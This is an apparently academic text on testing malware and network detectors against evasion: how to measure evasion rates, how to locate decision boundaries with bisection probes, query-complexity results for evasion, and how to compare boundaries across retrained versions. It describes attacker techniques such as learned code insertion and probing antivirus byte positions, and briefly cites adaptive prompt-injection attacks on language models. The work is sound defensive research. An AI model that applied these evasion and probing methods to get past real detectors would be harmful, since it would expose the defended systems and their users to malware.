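Most known methods of evading malware detectors add harmless material, change details the program does not need, or rewrite necessary parts in a form that has the same effect. To evade network detectors, attackers change the timing, size or number of packets. How attackers choose among possible changes depends on their access to the detector. With full access, they can calculate which change lowers the score most. Otherwise, they can develop the evasion on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real detector, or submit variants to the detector and learn from its verdicts.

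A good test includes methods that differ in these respects. Carlini and colleagues warn against running several nearly identical attacks, which makes a test look broader than it is. They also recommend comparing attacks with random changes, and a large evaluation of Android malware detectors supports this recommendation.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which fragments of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to submit the result. They tested it against seven types of detector with three sets of features, and allowed 20 submissions per app. The program received only verdicts and had trained on a substitute detector, which often differed from the target in design, features or training period. On average, it evaded detection with 78.8% of the apps. Three earlier methods achieved between 56.6%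 and 65.2% with the same code fragments. Choosing fragments at random achieved 59.4%, better than one of the three. Much of the earlier methods' success therefore came from the available changes and the number of attempts, but a tester who had run only those methods might have credited it to their strategy.

These figures also rest partly on calculation, because McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each code fragment would change an app's features and ran the evaluation on those predicted changes. Pierazzi and colleagues had warned that the same added code can have different side effects in different programs, so results on fully rebuilt apps might differ somewhat.

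### Replaying, reapplying and re-optimising

Testers can reuse a known attack on a new version of a detector in three ways. They can replay stored samples that evaded an earlier version, reapply the same technique to malware it has not been used on before, or re-optimise the attack by searching again for the changes that work best against the current version. Each method takes more effort than the one before it, and passing it is stronger evidence that the detector resists the attack.

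Replaying stored samples is the easiest test to run, but it is also the easiest for a detector to pass without resisting the underlying technique. For example, 200 altered files kept by testers could end up, correctly labelled, in the next training set if someone uploads them to a scanning service from which the detector's developers collect malware. A detector that memorised those files would flag all of them, even though the same technique might still work on every new file. Keeping the stored samples out of training prevents this, but they were still made to evade an older version of the detector. They may fail against the new version only because its decision boundary has moved slightly, in which case a minor adjustment would make them work again.

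McFadden and colleagues compared replaying samples that had evaded a substitute detector with applying the learned evasion technique directly to the target detector. When the two detectors had the same design and features but had learned from different years' data, much like two versions of one detector, the replayed samples evaded the target 59.4% of the time and the technique succeeded 96.6% of the time. Across all combinations of detectors, the figures were 43.3% and 78.8%. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since a stored sample is fixed and the technique could submit up to 20 variants. On average, the technique overtook the stored samples within about three submissions.

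The same study gives a rough idea of how much re-optimising an attack helps. The researchers hardened detectors by adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking a detector and adding the successful samples to its training data. Attack policies they had trained earlier then succeeded only 0.1% of the time, averaged over three years. When they trained the attack against the hardened detectors, with access to the scores, it succeeded 9.9% of the time. The two measurements cover different periods, so the ratio is only approximate, but a team that ran only the first test would have thought its detector almost impossible to evade.

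Defences for language models show a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examines attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. Against one model with various defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best attack that adapted to the defence.

Carlini and colleagues, writing about researchers who want to show that a new defence works, consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". They are right for that purpose, but an operator who retrains every week also wants to know whether this week's version is worse than the last one. Replayed and reapplied attacks can help answer that, because the attack stays the same while the detector changes.

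### Evasion rate and margin

The basic measurement is the evasion rate of each technique:

evasion rate = altered inputs accepted / altered inputs tested

An evasion rate should count only altered inputs that still work and whose originals the detector flagged. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) shows why the second condition matters. The researchers altered Windows malware with five existing tools and tested it on a widely used detector trained on EMBER, a 2018 dataset. The evasion rates were 98.35% for malware grouped by family and 92.20% for malware grouped by type. But these rates include files that the detector had missed before any alteration. It had flagged only 42.1% of the original files in the first group and 73.4% in the second, so a tool that changed nothing would have had an evasion rate of about 58% on the first group. The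 five tools clearly did far more than that, but a weak technique could look impressive when measured this way.

Testers should report evasion rates separately for each technique, since an average can hide a serious weakness. It also helps to count the samples that get past the detector with at least one technique. Suppose two techniques are tried on the same 100 samples, and each gets a different 10 past the detector. Each technique's evasion rate is 10%, as is the pooled rate over all 200 attempts, but an attacker who can try both succeeds with 20% of the samples. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-sample count.

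A detector that flagged everything would have an evasion rate of zero, so testers also have to measure false alarms. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors that tests for both. The organisers assess an entry's robustness only if it flags no more than 1% of benign apps. In the feature-space contest, they measure how much malware it catches when the attacker may change 0, 25, 50 or 100 features. Two detectors that catch the same share of unaltered malware can differ greatly in how much they catch after 100 changes.

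The evasion rate changes only when an input crosses the threshold. The margin, the difference between an input's score and the threshold, can give an earlier warning:

m(x) = s(x) − r

Suppose three altered inputs lie in the same direction from the example detector's mean, at distances 1.30, 1.20 and 1.06. The table shows what happens as the mean moves towards them.

| Shift of the mean | Margins | Evasion rate |
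|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10, −0.04 | 33% |

The first shift changes all three margins but not the evasion rate. The smallest margin is usually the most informative, because it shows how close the attack came to working. When an evasion succeeds, a small negative margin suggests that slight side effects in a real program could undo it.

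Margins from two versions are comparable only if the versions use the same scale, since doubling every score and the threshold also doubles every margin. If the threshold r is positive, dividing each margin by r corrects for this. If the threshold is zero, testers can instead divide by the spread of the classifier's scores on a fixed set of inputs.

### Zero evasions in 100 attempts

Suppose that testers draw 100 malicious samples at random from a large collection, alter each by the same technique, and find that the detector flags all of them. If the true evasion rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

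p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the technique's evasion rate on such samples is below about 3%. After n attempts with no evasions, the bound is roughly 3/n. It falls below 1% after 299 attempts and below 0.1% after 2,995.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 100 samples were ten close variants of each of ten programs, the variants of a program might all pass or all fail. The test would then contain only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26%.

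The test result also applies only to the way the testers chose their samples and alterations. An attacker can make more attempts than the testers did. If the true evasion rate is 1%, testers who make 100 independent attempts have a 37% chance of seeing no evasions, but an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success.

An attacker who searches does much better still. Suppose an input lies at distance 1.05 from the example detector's mean and any change of size 0.06 is possible. With two features, a change in a random direction brings the input inside the boundary 18% of the time. With 100 features, it does so less than once in a trillion trillion attempts, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the mean. A hundred random attempts would all fail, and the testers would report a bound of 3%. But an attacker who moves straight towards the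 mean reaches a distance of 0.99 and succeeds on the first attempt. The bound does not apply to this attacker, however many random attempts the testers make. Attackers can find the right direction with the same methods that testers use to locate the boundary.

### Malware that evaded antivirus products

Samples altered in a laboratory may not resemble what attackers use. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected real evasive files instead. Their dataset describes more than 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of the products detected at first. In a new scan at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products detected each file.

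The researchers trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of data and tested it on the last 12. On the ordinary test set, it caught 94.48% of malware while flagging 1% of benign files. They then replaced the malware in the test set with the challenge set but kept the benign files. They compared results using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of files that are malicious.

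| Malicious files tested | Number | Share of all files tested | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2% | 0.5722 |

Some of the fall from 0.9971 to 0.5722 is because malicious files are rarer in the challenge test, which makes high precision harder to achieve. The test on new families is a fairer comparison. Malicious files were even rarer in that test, yet the classifier did much better. The challenge files are therefore difficult for some reason besides their rarity and, in most cases, besides the novelty of their families.

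The challenge set shows that a detector can perform well on average and still perform poorly on evasive malware. It does not show how the files evaded detection or whether their makers altered them to do so. It also leaves out the most successful evasive files, those that antivirus products still had not detected when the researchers checked again. The set is fixed and public, so using it on any later detector is a replay test, with the same risk that its files enter the training data.

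### What known attacks reveal about new ones

Barreno and colleagues warned that attackers will turn to methods the tests leave out, and a later experiment supports this. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code fragments. An attack limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Both attacks learned by the same method and differed only in the fragments they could use. A low evasion rate for known methods therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate for new ones.

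Hardening a detector against one attack sometimes helps it resist another. When McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against their own learned attack, an older attack not used in the training succeeded 16.3% of the time. When they hardened detectors against the older attack instead, that attack succeeded 35.6% of the time and the learned attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. They attribute the difference to the learned attack having exposed the detectors to many more combinations of changes. But the protection was uneven, and the older attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of the seven detectors hardened with the learned attack.

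Known attacks are more reliable for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. One working evasion proves that the detector has a gap, and attackers can easily use published methods. Known attacks can also reveal that retraining has weakened a detector. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month with 400 new, correctly labelled samples, as an operator might do to keep up with concept drift. Over three years, the detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught, rose from 29.5 to 47.9 out of 100, but the success rate of the same unchanged attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Nobody had poisoned the data, and an operator who tracked only the F1 score would have seen an improvement. When the researchers added newly altered malware to each monthly update, the attack's success rate stayed at 0.6% and the F1 score was slightly higher,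 at 49.0.

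## Locating the boundary with probes

An evasion test shows whether particular inputs cross the decision boundary. A defender can also locate the boundary by choosing a path from an accepted input to a flagged one and searching along it for the point where the verdict changes.

### Bisecting a path

The usual search is bisection. The tester runs the detector on the input halfway along the path. If the detector accepts it, the verdict must change between that input and the flagged end; otherwise, it changes in the other half. The tester then repeats the test at the midpoint of the half where the verdict changes.

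Suppose that the path runs from the example detector's mean to the malicious input at distance 1.5:

| Query | Distance tested | Verdict | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | accepted | 0.750 and 1.500 |
| 2 | 1.125 | flagged | 0.750 and 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.938 | accepted | 0.938 and 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.031 | flagged | 0.938 and 1.031 |
| 5 | 0.984 | accepted | 0.984 and 1.031 |
| 6 | 1.008 | flagged | 0.984 and 1.008 |
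| 7 | 0.996 | accepted | 0.996 and 1.008 |
| 8 | 1.002 | flagged | 0.996 and 1.002 |

Eight queries leave an interval about 0.006 long around the true value of 1. In general, narrowing a path of length L to an interval no longer than η takes

k = log₂(L / η), rounded up

queries. For L = 1.5 and η = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.2, which rounds up to 8. No other method that uses only verdicts has a better worst case, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, point out. Each verdict has two possible values, so k verdicts can distinguish at most 2^k positions. Extra precision is cheap, since a result ten times as precise costs only three or four more queries.

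### Unreliable verdicts and multiple crossings

Bisection works only if the detector always gives the same verdict on the same input. A detector that learns during the test breaks this condition. The example detector adds every input it accepts to its memory, so the four accepted probes in the table would together shift its mean by about 0.0037, more than half the length of the final interval. A team that ran many such searches in one direction would poison its own detector. Testers should therefore query a frozen copy, or at least keep their probes out of the training data.

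Verdicts can also vary between runs of the same program. For one experiment, *Tarallo* kept only the malware that the target detector flagged in every run, and testers can apply the same rule to the two ends of a path. The midpoints need more care because a single wrong verdict permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all eight would be right only 66% of the time. Testing each midpoint three times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 94%. Testing each five times raises it to 99% and requires 40 queries.

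Majority verdicts help less very close to the boundary, where a noisy detector may flag the same input half the time. Testers can report a band there instead of a point. The band might run from the last position at which the detector flagged at most one of 20 repeats to the first at which it flagged at least 19. Retesting both ends of the final interval is also worthwhile, because a changed verdict at either end means that the detector is noisy or that someone updated it during the search.

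Bisection also assumes that the verdict changes only once along the path. Suppose the example detector accepted a second stretch of the path, from 1.12 to 1.26. It would then accept the second query, at 1.125, and the search would end at 1.26, missing the crossings at 1 and 1.12. To avoid this, the tester can first check 14 points, 0.1 apart, and then bisect every gap in which the verdict changes. That takes 26 queries here and finds all three crossings, though it could still miss a stretch shorter than 0.1.

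A straight path from an accepted input to a flagged one crosses the boundary exactly once if either the accepted inputs or the flagged inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The example detector accepts everything within a sphere, which is convex, so one bisection search finds the only crossing on such a path. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general, or to curved paths.

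### What scores and gradients add

A tester who sees scores as well as verdicts can estimate where the score will reach the threshold. For example, a path past the example detector's mean, from (0, 0.6) to (1.5, 0.6), crosses the boundary where the first feature is 0.8. The scores at the two ends are 0.600 and 1.616. A straight line through these scores reaches the threshold of 1 at 0.591, so the tester queries that point, replaces the accepted end with it and draws a new line. The next two estimates are 0.776 and 0.798. The third query is within 0.003 of the crossing, whereas bisection needs nine queries to narrow the interval to that width.

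Scores are more valuable still for finding out which direction leads to the boundary fastest. The gradient of the score, written ∇s, is the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature. A tester with access to the model's parameters can often calculate it in one step. With scores alone, the tester can estimate it by changing one feature at a time, which takes 101 queries for 100 features. If the score is smooth, the distance to the nearest part of the boundary is roughly

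|s(x) − r| / ‖∇s(x)‖

For the example detector, this is exact. An input at (0.6, 0.6) has a score of 0.849 and a gradient of length 1, so the boundary is at a distance of 0.151, directly away from the mean.

Someone who sees only verdicts has to search for that direction, usually by assuming something about the boundary's shape. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses three such methods, including SurFree, which approximates the boundary as flat, and RayS, which searches for the nearest crossing among a finite set of directions. A flat approximation works well close to a smooth boundary but badly near a corner.

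Gradients describe only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. In a decision tree, the score stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Owners can use gradients to find weak directions, but they should confirm each crossing with verdicts from the complete system, because a processing step before the model or a rule applied after it can change the verdict without affecting the gradient.

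### Choosing paths

A path is worth measuring if an attacker might follow it or want to push the boundary along it. To study evasion, a tester can start from a real malicious input and apply a known technique with increasing strength, such as adding more and more harmless code. To watch for poisoning, the tester can follow a path from the centre of the normal data to a malicious input that an attacker might want accepted.

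The direction matters a great deal. Suppose that poisoning shifts the example detector's mean by 0.1 towards a target. If a path leaves the original mean at an angle θ to the target, its crossing moves from 1 to

t = 0.1 cos θ + √(1 − 0.01 sin² θ)

On a path straight towards the target, the crossing moves to 1.1. At 60 degrees it moves to 1.046. At a right angle it moves to 0.995, a change too small for the eight-query search to measure reliably. With 100 features, a random direction is nearly always close to a right angle, so the crossing typically moves by only about 0.01. Testing a few paths towards likely targets is therefore more informative than testing many random ones.

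The boundary may also be much closer along a path to one kind of accepted traffic than along paths to others. An attacker could disguise stolen data leaving a network as web browsing, a video call or a nightly backup, so testers can measure one path towards each kind of normal traffic the attacker could plausibly imitate.

### Discrete features and working inputs

Many features can take only certain values, so there may be no midpoint to test. Suppose a detector flags a network scan at 60 connections a minute and accepts it at 4. By trying whole numbers in between, the tester might learn after six queries that the detector accepts the scan at 22 connections a minute and flags it at 23. No finer measurement is possible, and an operator can easily understand the result.

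When features are only present or absent, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, start with a flagged input and change its features one at a time until it matches an accepted one. The verdict must change at some step, and the inputs just before and after that step differ in a single feature. Checking every step takes as many queries as there are features to change, while bisecting the sequence takes only 10 queries for 1,000 features. Changing the features in a different order may lead to a different point on the boundary.

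Every input on the path must also be valid, as in an evasion test. For software, testers can build each intermediate program and record the features the detector actually extracts from it, since side effects may have moved the program off the intended path.

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used bisection to find which byte positions 11 antivirus products relied on to detect real malicious programs of up to one megabyte. They overwrote part of each program with neutral bytes and used the verdicts to narrow down the positions. Finding one position took about 19 queries on average, close to the 20 halvings needed to search a million positions. If the product still flagged the file after they neutralised that position, they searched for another, using 67 queries per file on average. In 93% of cases they found fewer than 20 decisive positions.

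The researchers checked their results against ClamAV, an antivirus program with public detection signatures. They could recover the relevant part of the signature match for most files, and in 97% of those it overlapped the positions they had found. Their search left the start of each file intact where possible so that the products could still read the file, but it did not require the altered program to run. The crossings therefore show what a product depends on, but not whether an attacker could exploit one.

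Some paths never reach the boundary. Lowd and Meek tested spam filters by swapping words between the body of a spam message and the body of a legitimate one. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against another, no swap changed the verdict, because features outside the message body decided it. A tester should record such a path as having no crossing within the permitted changes, because it would be important if a crossing appeared there after retraining.

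### How many queries evasion needs

Lowd and Meek also asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap evasion. Their attacker has a malicious message xᵃ that they would ideally send, as well as one flagged and one accepted example. The attacker can submit any input and see the verdict, and pays for every change to the ideal message:

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + … + a_D|x_D − x_Dᵃ|

Here D is the number of features and each a is the cost of changing one feature by one unit. The attacker wants an accepted input whose cost is close to the minimum. The attack is efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially with D, such as in proportion to D or D², rather than exponentially.

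They proved this is possible for linear detectors, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. If the features are continuous, the attacker finds one point close to the boundary by bisection, then searches from that point along each of the other features to find its weight relative to the first. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and costs 3 per unit of change, another has weight 2 and costs 1 per unit, and the score has to fall by 4. Changing the first feature costs 4 and changing the second costs 2, even though the first has the greater weight. A defender can use the same ratio to choose paths.

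If features can only be present or absent, even deciding whether a particular feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. Without knowing which features matter, the attacker can start from the accepted example and repeatedly undo one change, or replace two changes with one, whenever the detector still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that when every change counts equally, this procedure ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

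They tried a faster version on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to add or remove, the attack took a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. That is a lot of queries for someone sending test emails, but the researchers designed the method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries.

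Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to detectors for which either the accepted or the flagged inputs form a convex set. This class includes the example detector and all linear detectors, for which both sets are convex. In the table, L is the number of bisection steps needed for the desired accuracy.

| Convex set | How the attacker measures cost | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged inputs | Weighted sum of changes | At most about L + √L·D |
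| Accepted inputs | Weighted sum of changes or straight-line distance | At most about D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| Flagged inputs | Straight-line distance | Exponential in D, in the worst case |

The attack in the top row is efficient because it can rule out a whole region of inputs by testing only the corners. All inputs with a cost of at most C form a diamond around xᵃ with 2D corners, and each corner differs from xᵃ in a single feature. If the flagged set is convex and contains every corner, it contains the whole diamond. With 100 features, 200 queries can therefore rule out every evasion with a cost of C or less. If the detector accepts any of the corners, the attacker has found an evasion at that cost and can look for one with a lower cost. If the flagged set is convex, a defender can use the same test to prove that the detector flags every input in the diamond, including those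 nobody has tested.

The argument fails for straight-line distance. The corresponding region is a ball, which has no corners, and the detector may accept a small part of it between the tested points. Nelson and colleagues prove that, with 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum distance can then take more than 10³⁷ queries.

All these results assume that the detector never changes and always gives the same verdict on the same input, and that the attacker knows its features and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real queries have to be real objects, such as emails, and that replies may be noisy. The exponential bound is also for the worst-case convex shape, and an attacker who knows more about the shape can use far fewer queries. For example, if the attacker knows that the accepted region is a sphere in 100 dimensions, 101 suitably positioned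 boundary crossings determine it. Finding each crossing takes eight queries, so the total is about 800.

### Why local crossings do not make a map

Attackers can carry out these attacks without mapping most of the boundary. Confirming that no part of it has moved is much harder for a defender. Suppose a team wants to measure enough paths from the example detector's mean to have one within 10 degrees of every direction. It needs 18 paths with two features, at least 132 with three, and more than 10⁷⁶ with 100.

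The team might hope to manage with fewer paths by inferring the rest of the boundary from its shape. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, show that convexity alone does not allow this. They prove that learning an arbitrary convex region in d dimensions to within a relative error of ε can take at least

2^(c√(d/ε))

queries for some constant c, even if the learner chooses every query and also receives random points from inside the region.

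Goyal and Rademacher's proof starts with the many-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has 8 faces in three dimensions and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in 100 dimensions. A low pyramid can be added to any face while keeping the shape convex, so each face may or may not have one. Testing a point in one pyramid reveals nothing about the others, so a team that tested a million faces would know almost nothing about which of the rest have pyramids. The proof then combines several such shapes so that the regions differ substantially in volume.

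According to *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019), verdicts for some convex regions are almost impossible to predict, even if the regions are symmetric about their centre. When inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with n features, no method that makes a polynomial number of queries can always beat random guessing by more than about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

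In practice, a team often has a fixed set of working samples and wants to infer some of their verdicts from others. If the accepted region is convex, any sample in the triangle between three accepted samples is also accepted. But *Active Learning a Convex Body in Low Dimensions* (2019) notes that the team may have to test every sample if none of them lies between the others. For example, if the samples are arranged in a circle, a convex region could include any selection of them and exclude the rest. With many features, few samples lie between others, so this difficulty also arises in practice.

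Real detectors are probably easier to map than these constructions. A neural network or decision tree learns its boundary from data, without anyone deliberately adding pyramids to arbitrary faces. But an attacker who plants a backdoor creates an accepted region where the defender has no particular reason to look. Measured crossings are therefore evidence about the paths a team has chosen and inputs very close to them. Claims about the rest of the boundary need further assumptions about how the detector works.

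### Attackers can use the same methods

A record of where a detector's verdict changes can also show attackers how to evade it. Lowd and Meek recognised that solving an attacker's problem might seem counterproductive, but argued that defenders have to learn a classifier's weaknesses to fix them. Nelson and colleagues thought their algorithms would help analysts more than attackers, who would face obstacles such as noisy replies and unknown features.

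The later antivirus study weakens that reassurance. Yang and colleagues trained models on their measurements to predict which parts of new files each product depends on. They then altered those parts and evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average. The information also went out of date slowly, since the models' agreement with the products' verdicts fell by only 1.59% over seven months. A defender's own crossings deserve at least as much protection, because they may come from better access and focus on the most damaging attacks.

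Defenders can also use anomaly detection to catch attempts to reverse-engineer a classifier through queries, as Miller and colleagues observed. Stateful detection does this by judging a sequence of queries together instead of separately. One method flags accounts that submit many inputs for which the classifier's two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, a sign that the inputs lie near a boundary. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, object that the flag may come too late, because by then the attacker is close to success and could switch to another account.

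Their own system groups similar queries and examines how the classifier's scores change within each group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier replies, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Frames from a security camera may look just as similar, but Lee and colleagues expect the frames' scores to show no trend. The system applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation between successive values, and flags the group if the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The defender needs the scores for this test, even if the attacker sees only verdicts.

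Lee and colleagues tested the system on two image classifiers with five attack methods, hiding the attack queries among ordinary images and camera stills. The system caught nearly all of the attack queries. It raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. On ImageNet, which has larger images, it flagged 6% of harmless queries on average and 9% in the worst case. Blacklight, an earlier system that relies on similarity alone, flagged 31% and 42% of harmless queries at its recommended settings and caught slightly fewer attacks.

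This is a clear improvement, but 6% is still a high rate when attacks are rare. In a stream of 7,000 harmless queries and 50 attack queries, it would produce about 420 false alarms. The experiments also covered only images. Defending a malware or network detector would require a different similarity measure, and the error rates might not carry over.

The system evaluates only groups of at least 15 similar queries. Attacks that must search for a direction normally send far more. In the same study, two methods that saw only the classifier's verdicts needed between 20,000 and 35,000 queries to defeat an undefended classifier. But an attacker who already knows a promising path can bisect it with eight queries. Red teams can test both cases by running a full search and a single bisection from an ordinary account and checking whether either raises an alarm.

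## Comparing boundaries between versions

A set of measured crossings describes one version of a detector. To find out how retraining affected the boundary, a team runs the same probes on the new version and compares the results with those from a reference version. The right comparison depends on whether the team wants to detect any change in the model or only boundary movement that is larger than expected.

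Checking whether a model has changed at all matters when nobody was supposed to change it, for example when a cloud company hosts it for a customer. A team that can read the model file can check this without probes by computing a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Probes are useful when the team can only send inputs to the running model. An operator who retrains a detector every week already knows that it has changed, but needs to know how far the boundary moved, in which direction, and whether ordinary retraining would have moved it that far.

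### Distance and sensitivity

The detector's verdict on a probe changes only if the boundary moves past the probe. Suppose the detector flags a probe at distance d outside the boundary, and the boundary there then moves outwards by u. The detector now accepts the probe if u is at least d and still flags it otherwise. The verdict on a probe inside the boundary changes only if the boundary moves inwards past it. To notice movement in either direction, a team needs a probe on each side of every crossing.

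The number of probes that react depends heavily on their distance from the boundary. Suppose a team places 200 probes on a line from the example detector's mean towards a target, and the mean then shifts towards that target. The table compares probes spaced evenly close to the boundary with probes spaced evenly over a long stretch of the line.

| Shift of the mean | Changed verdicts, probes at distances 0.95 to 1.05 | Changed verdicts, probes at distances 0 to 3 |
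|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 |

The boundary probes are 30 times as densely packed around the boundary as the other probes, so they are more sensitive to small shifts, but they cover a narrower range. Once the boundary has moved outwards by 0.05, all 100 outer probes have changed, so a shift of 0.3 gives the same result. A team can cover both small and large shifts with a few probes at increasing distances, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on each side. If the outer probes up to 0.05 change and the one at 0.1 does not, the boundary has moved outwards by between 0.05 and 0.1.

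### Verdicts, scores and crossings

The simplest measurement is the number of probes whose verdict changed, counted separately for each direction because a single total does not distinguish improvements from regressions. If 30 malicious probes go from accepted to flagged and 14 go from flagged to accepted, the detector catches 16 more probes than before but misses 14 that it used to catch.

Researchers who study model updates call such losses negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one classifies wrongly:

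NFR = (number of samples with old verdict right and new verdict wrong) / N

Positive flips are the opposite of negative flips, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) studies negative flips in malware detectors and calls them "security regression". Attackers can reuse old malware or modify it slightly, so an updated detector that misses it exposes the operator to attacks the previous version caught. Updates meant to strengthen a model can also cause negative flips. In experiments on image classifiers, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that some adversarial examples that had failed against the old model succeeded against a new one that was more robust overall.

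The negative flip rate requires a correct label for every sample. Many boundary probes have no correct label, because a point halfway between a normal request and an attack may be neither. For these probes, the team can count how many change from flagged to accepted and how many change from accepted to flagged.

A small boundary shift can also show up in a distant probe's score, even if its verdict stays the same. But scores can change while the boundary stays still, so a team should treat a changed score as a reason to measure the nearest crossings again.

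Displacement is the most direct measurement. The team stores a path and the position t at which the reference version's verdict changes, then finds the crossing on the same path in the new version:

displacement = t_new − t_reference

A crossing that moves from 1 to 1.1 radii along the path towards the target has a displacement of 0.1 radii. If each search ends with an interval 0.006 long and the team uses the midpoints, each position could be wrong by up to 0.003, so the displacement could be wrong by up to 0.006. Detecting smaller movements takes a few more bisection steps. If the boundary has hardly moved, the team may need only two tests, one at each end of the stored interval. If both verdicts are the same as before, the crossing is still between them. The team has to search again only if a verdict has changed.

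### A paired test on 200 probes

Suppose that a team has found 100 crossings on the reference version and placed one probe just inside and one just outside each of them, at equal distances. The reference version therefore accepts 100 probes and flags 100. After retraining, the results are:

| | New version accepts | New version flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version accepts | 97 | 3 |
| Reference version flags | 14 | 86 |

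The boundary has moved outwards past 14 probes and inwards past 3. The team wants to know whether this imbalance could easily arise if the boundary had no overall tendency to move outwards. In that case, each of the 17 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 14 or more heads in 17 tosses is

(680 + 136 + 17 + 1) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.0064

The four numbers count the ways to get 14, 15, 16 and 17 heads. An imbalance in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the team doubles the result and gets a two-sided p-value of about 0.013. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the 183 probes whose verdicts didn't change don't affect the p-value.

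Pairing the results by probe makes the test much more sensitive, because both versions receive the same probes and differences between probes cancel out. Without pairing, a team would know only that the reference version accepted 100 of 200 probes and the new version 111. The usual test for two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.27 for those totals, which is no evidence of a shift.

The test needs equal numbers of probes just inside and just outside the boundary. If 150 were outside and 50 inside, random movement would produce more changes to "accepted" even if the boundary had no tendency to move outward. The test also measures only the imbalance between the two directions of change. If 50 probes changed in each direction, the p-value would be 1, although the boundary had moved past half the probes. A team should therefore also check the total number of changes. If the detector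 always gives the same verdict on the same input, one changed verdict proves that the model changed, and no p-value is needed.

### Probes that change together

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the 17 changes are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 probes are ten variants of each of 20 programs, and that the 14 changes to "accepted" all come from two programs and the 3 changes to "flagged" from a third. The team then has two programs against one, which is no evidence of anything. A common approximation for the number of independent results in n probes, in groups of m with correlation ρ, is

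n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200 probes in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 36.

Boundary probes are especially likely to change together, since one shift can move a whole section of the boundary past them. If a team places probes around 20 crossings close to one target, and ordinary retraining moves the example detector's mean slightly towards that target, all 20 outer probes may change at once. The paired test would then give a p-value of about two in a million. The boundary has moved outwards there, but ordinary retraining might cause such a shift every other week.

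To find out whether a shift is larger than expected, a team can compare it with the shifts from retrainings it trusts. After each of 19 such retrainings, the team measures the displacement along every stored path and records the largest. If the next retraining is like the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest value of the 20. This comparison treats each retraining as one observation, so it stays valid however strongly the probes or paths depend on one another. However, the team needs 99 trusted retrainings to lower that chance to 1%, and those retrainings must represent normal conditions.

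Auditors of language models face a similar problem, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check whether a company that resells access to a language model serves the model it advertises. They ask the official model obscure factual questions, store the answers it repeats reliably, including wrong ones, and later ask the reseller's model the same questions.

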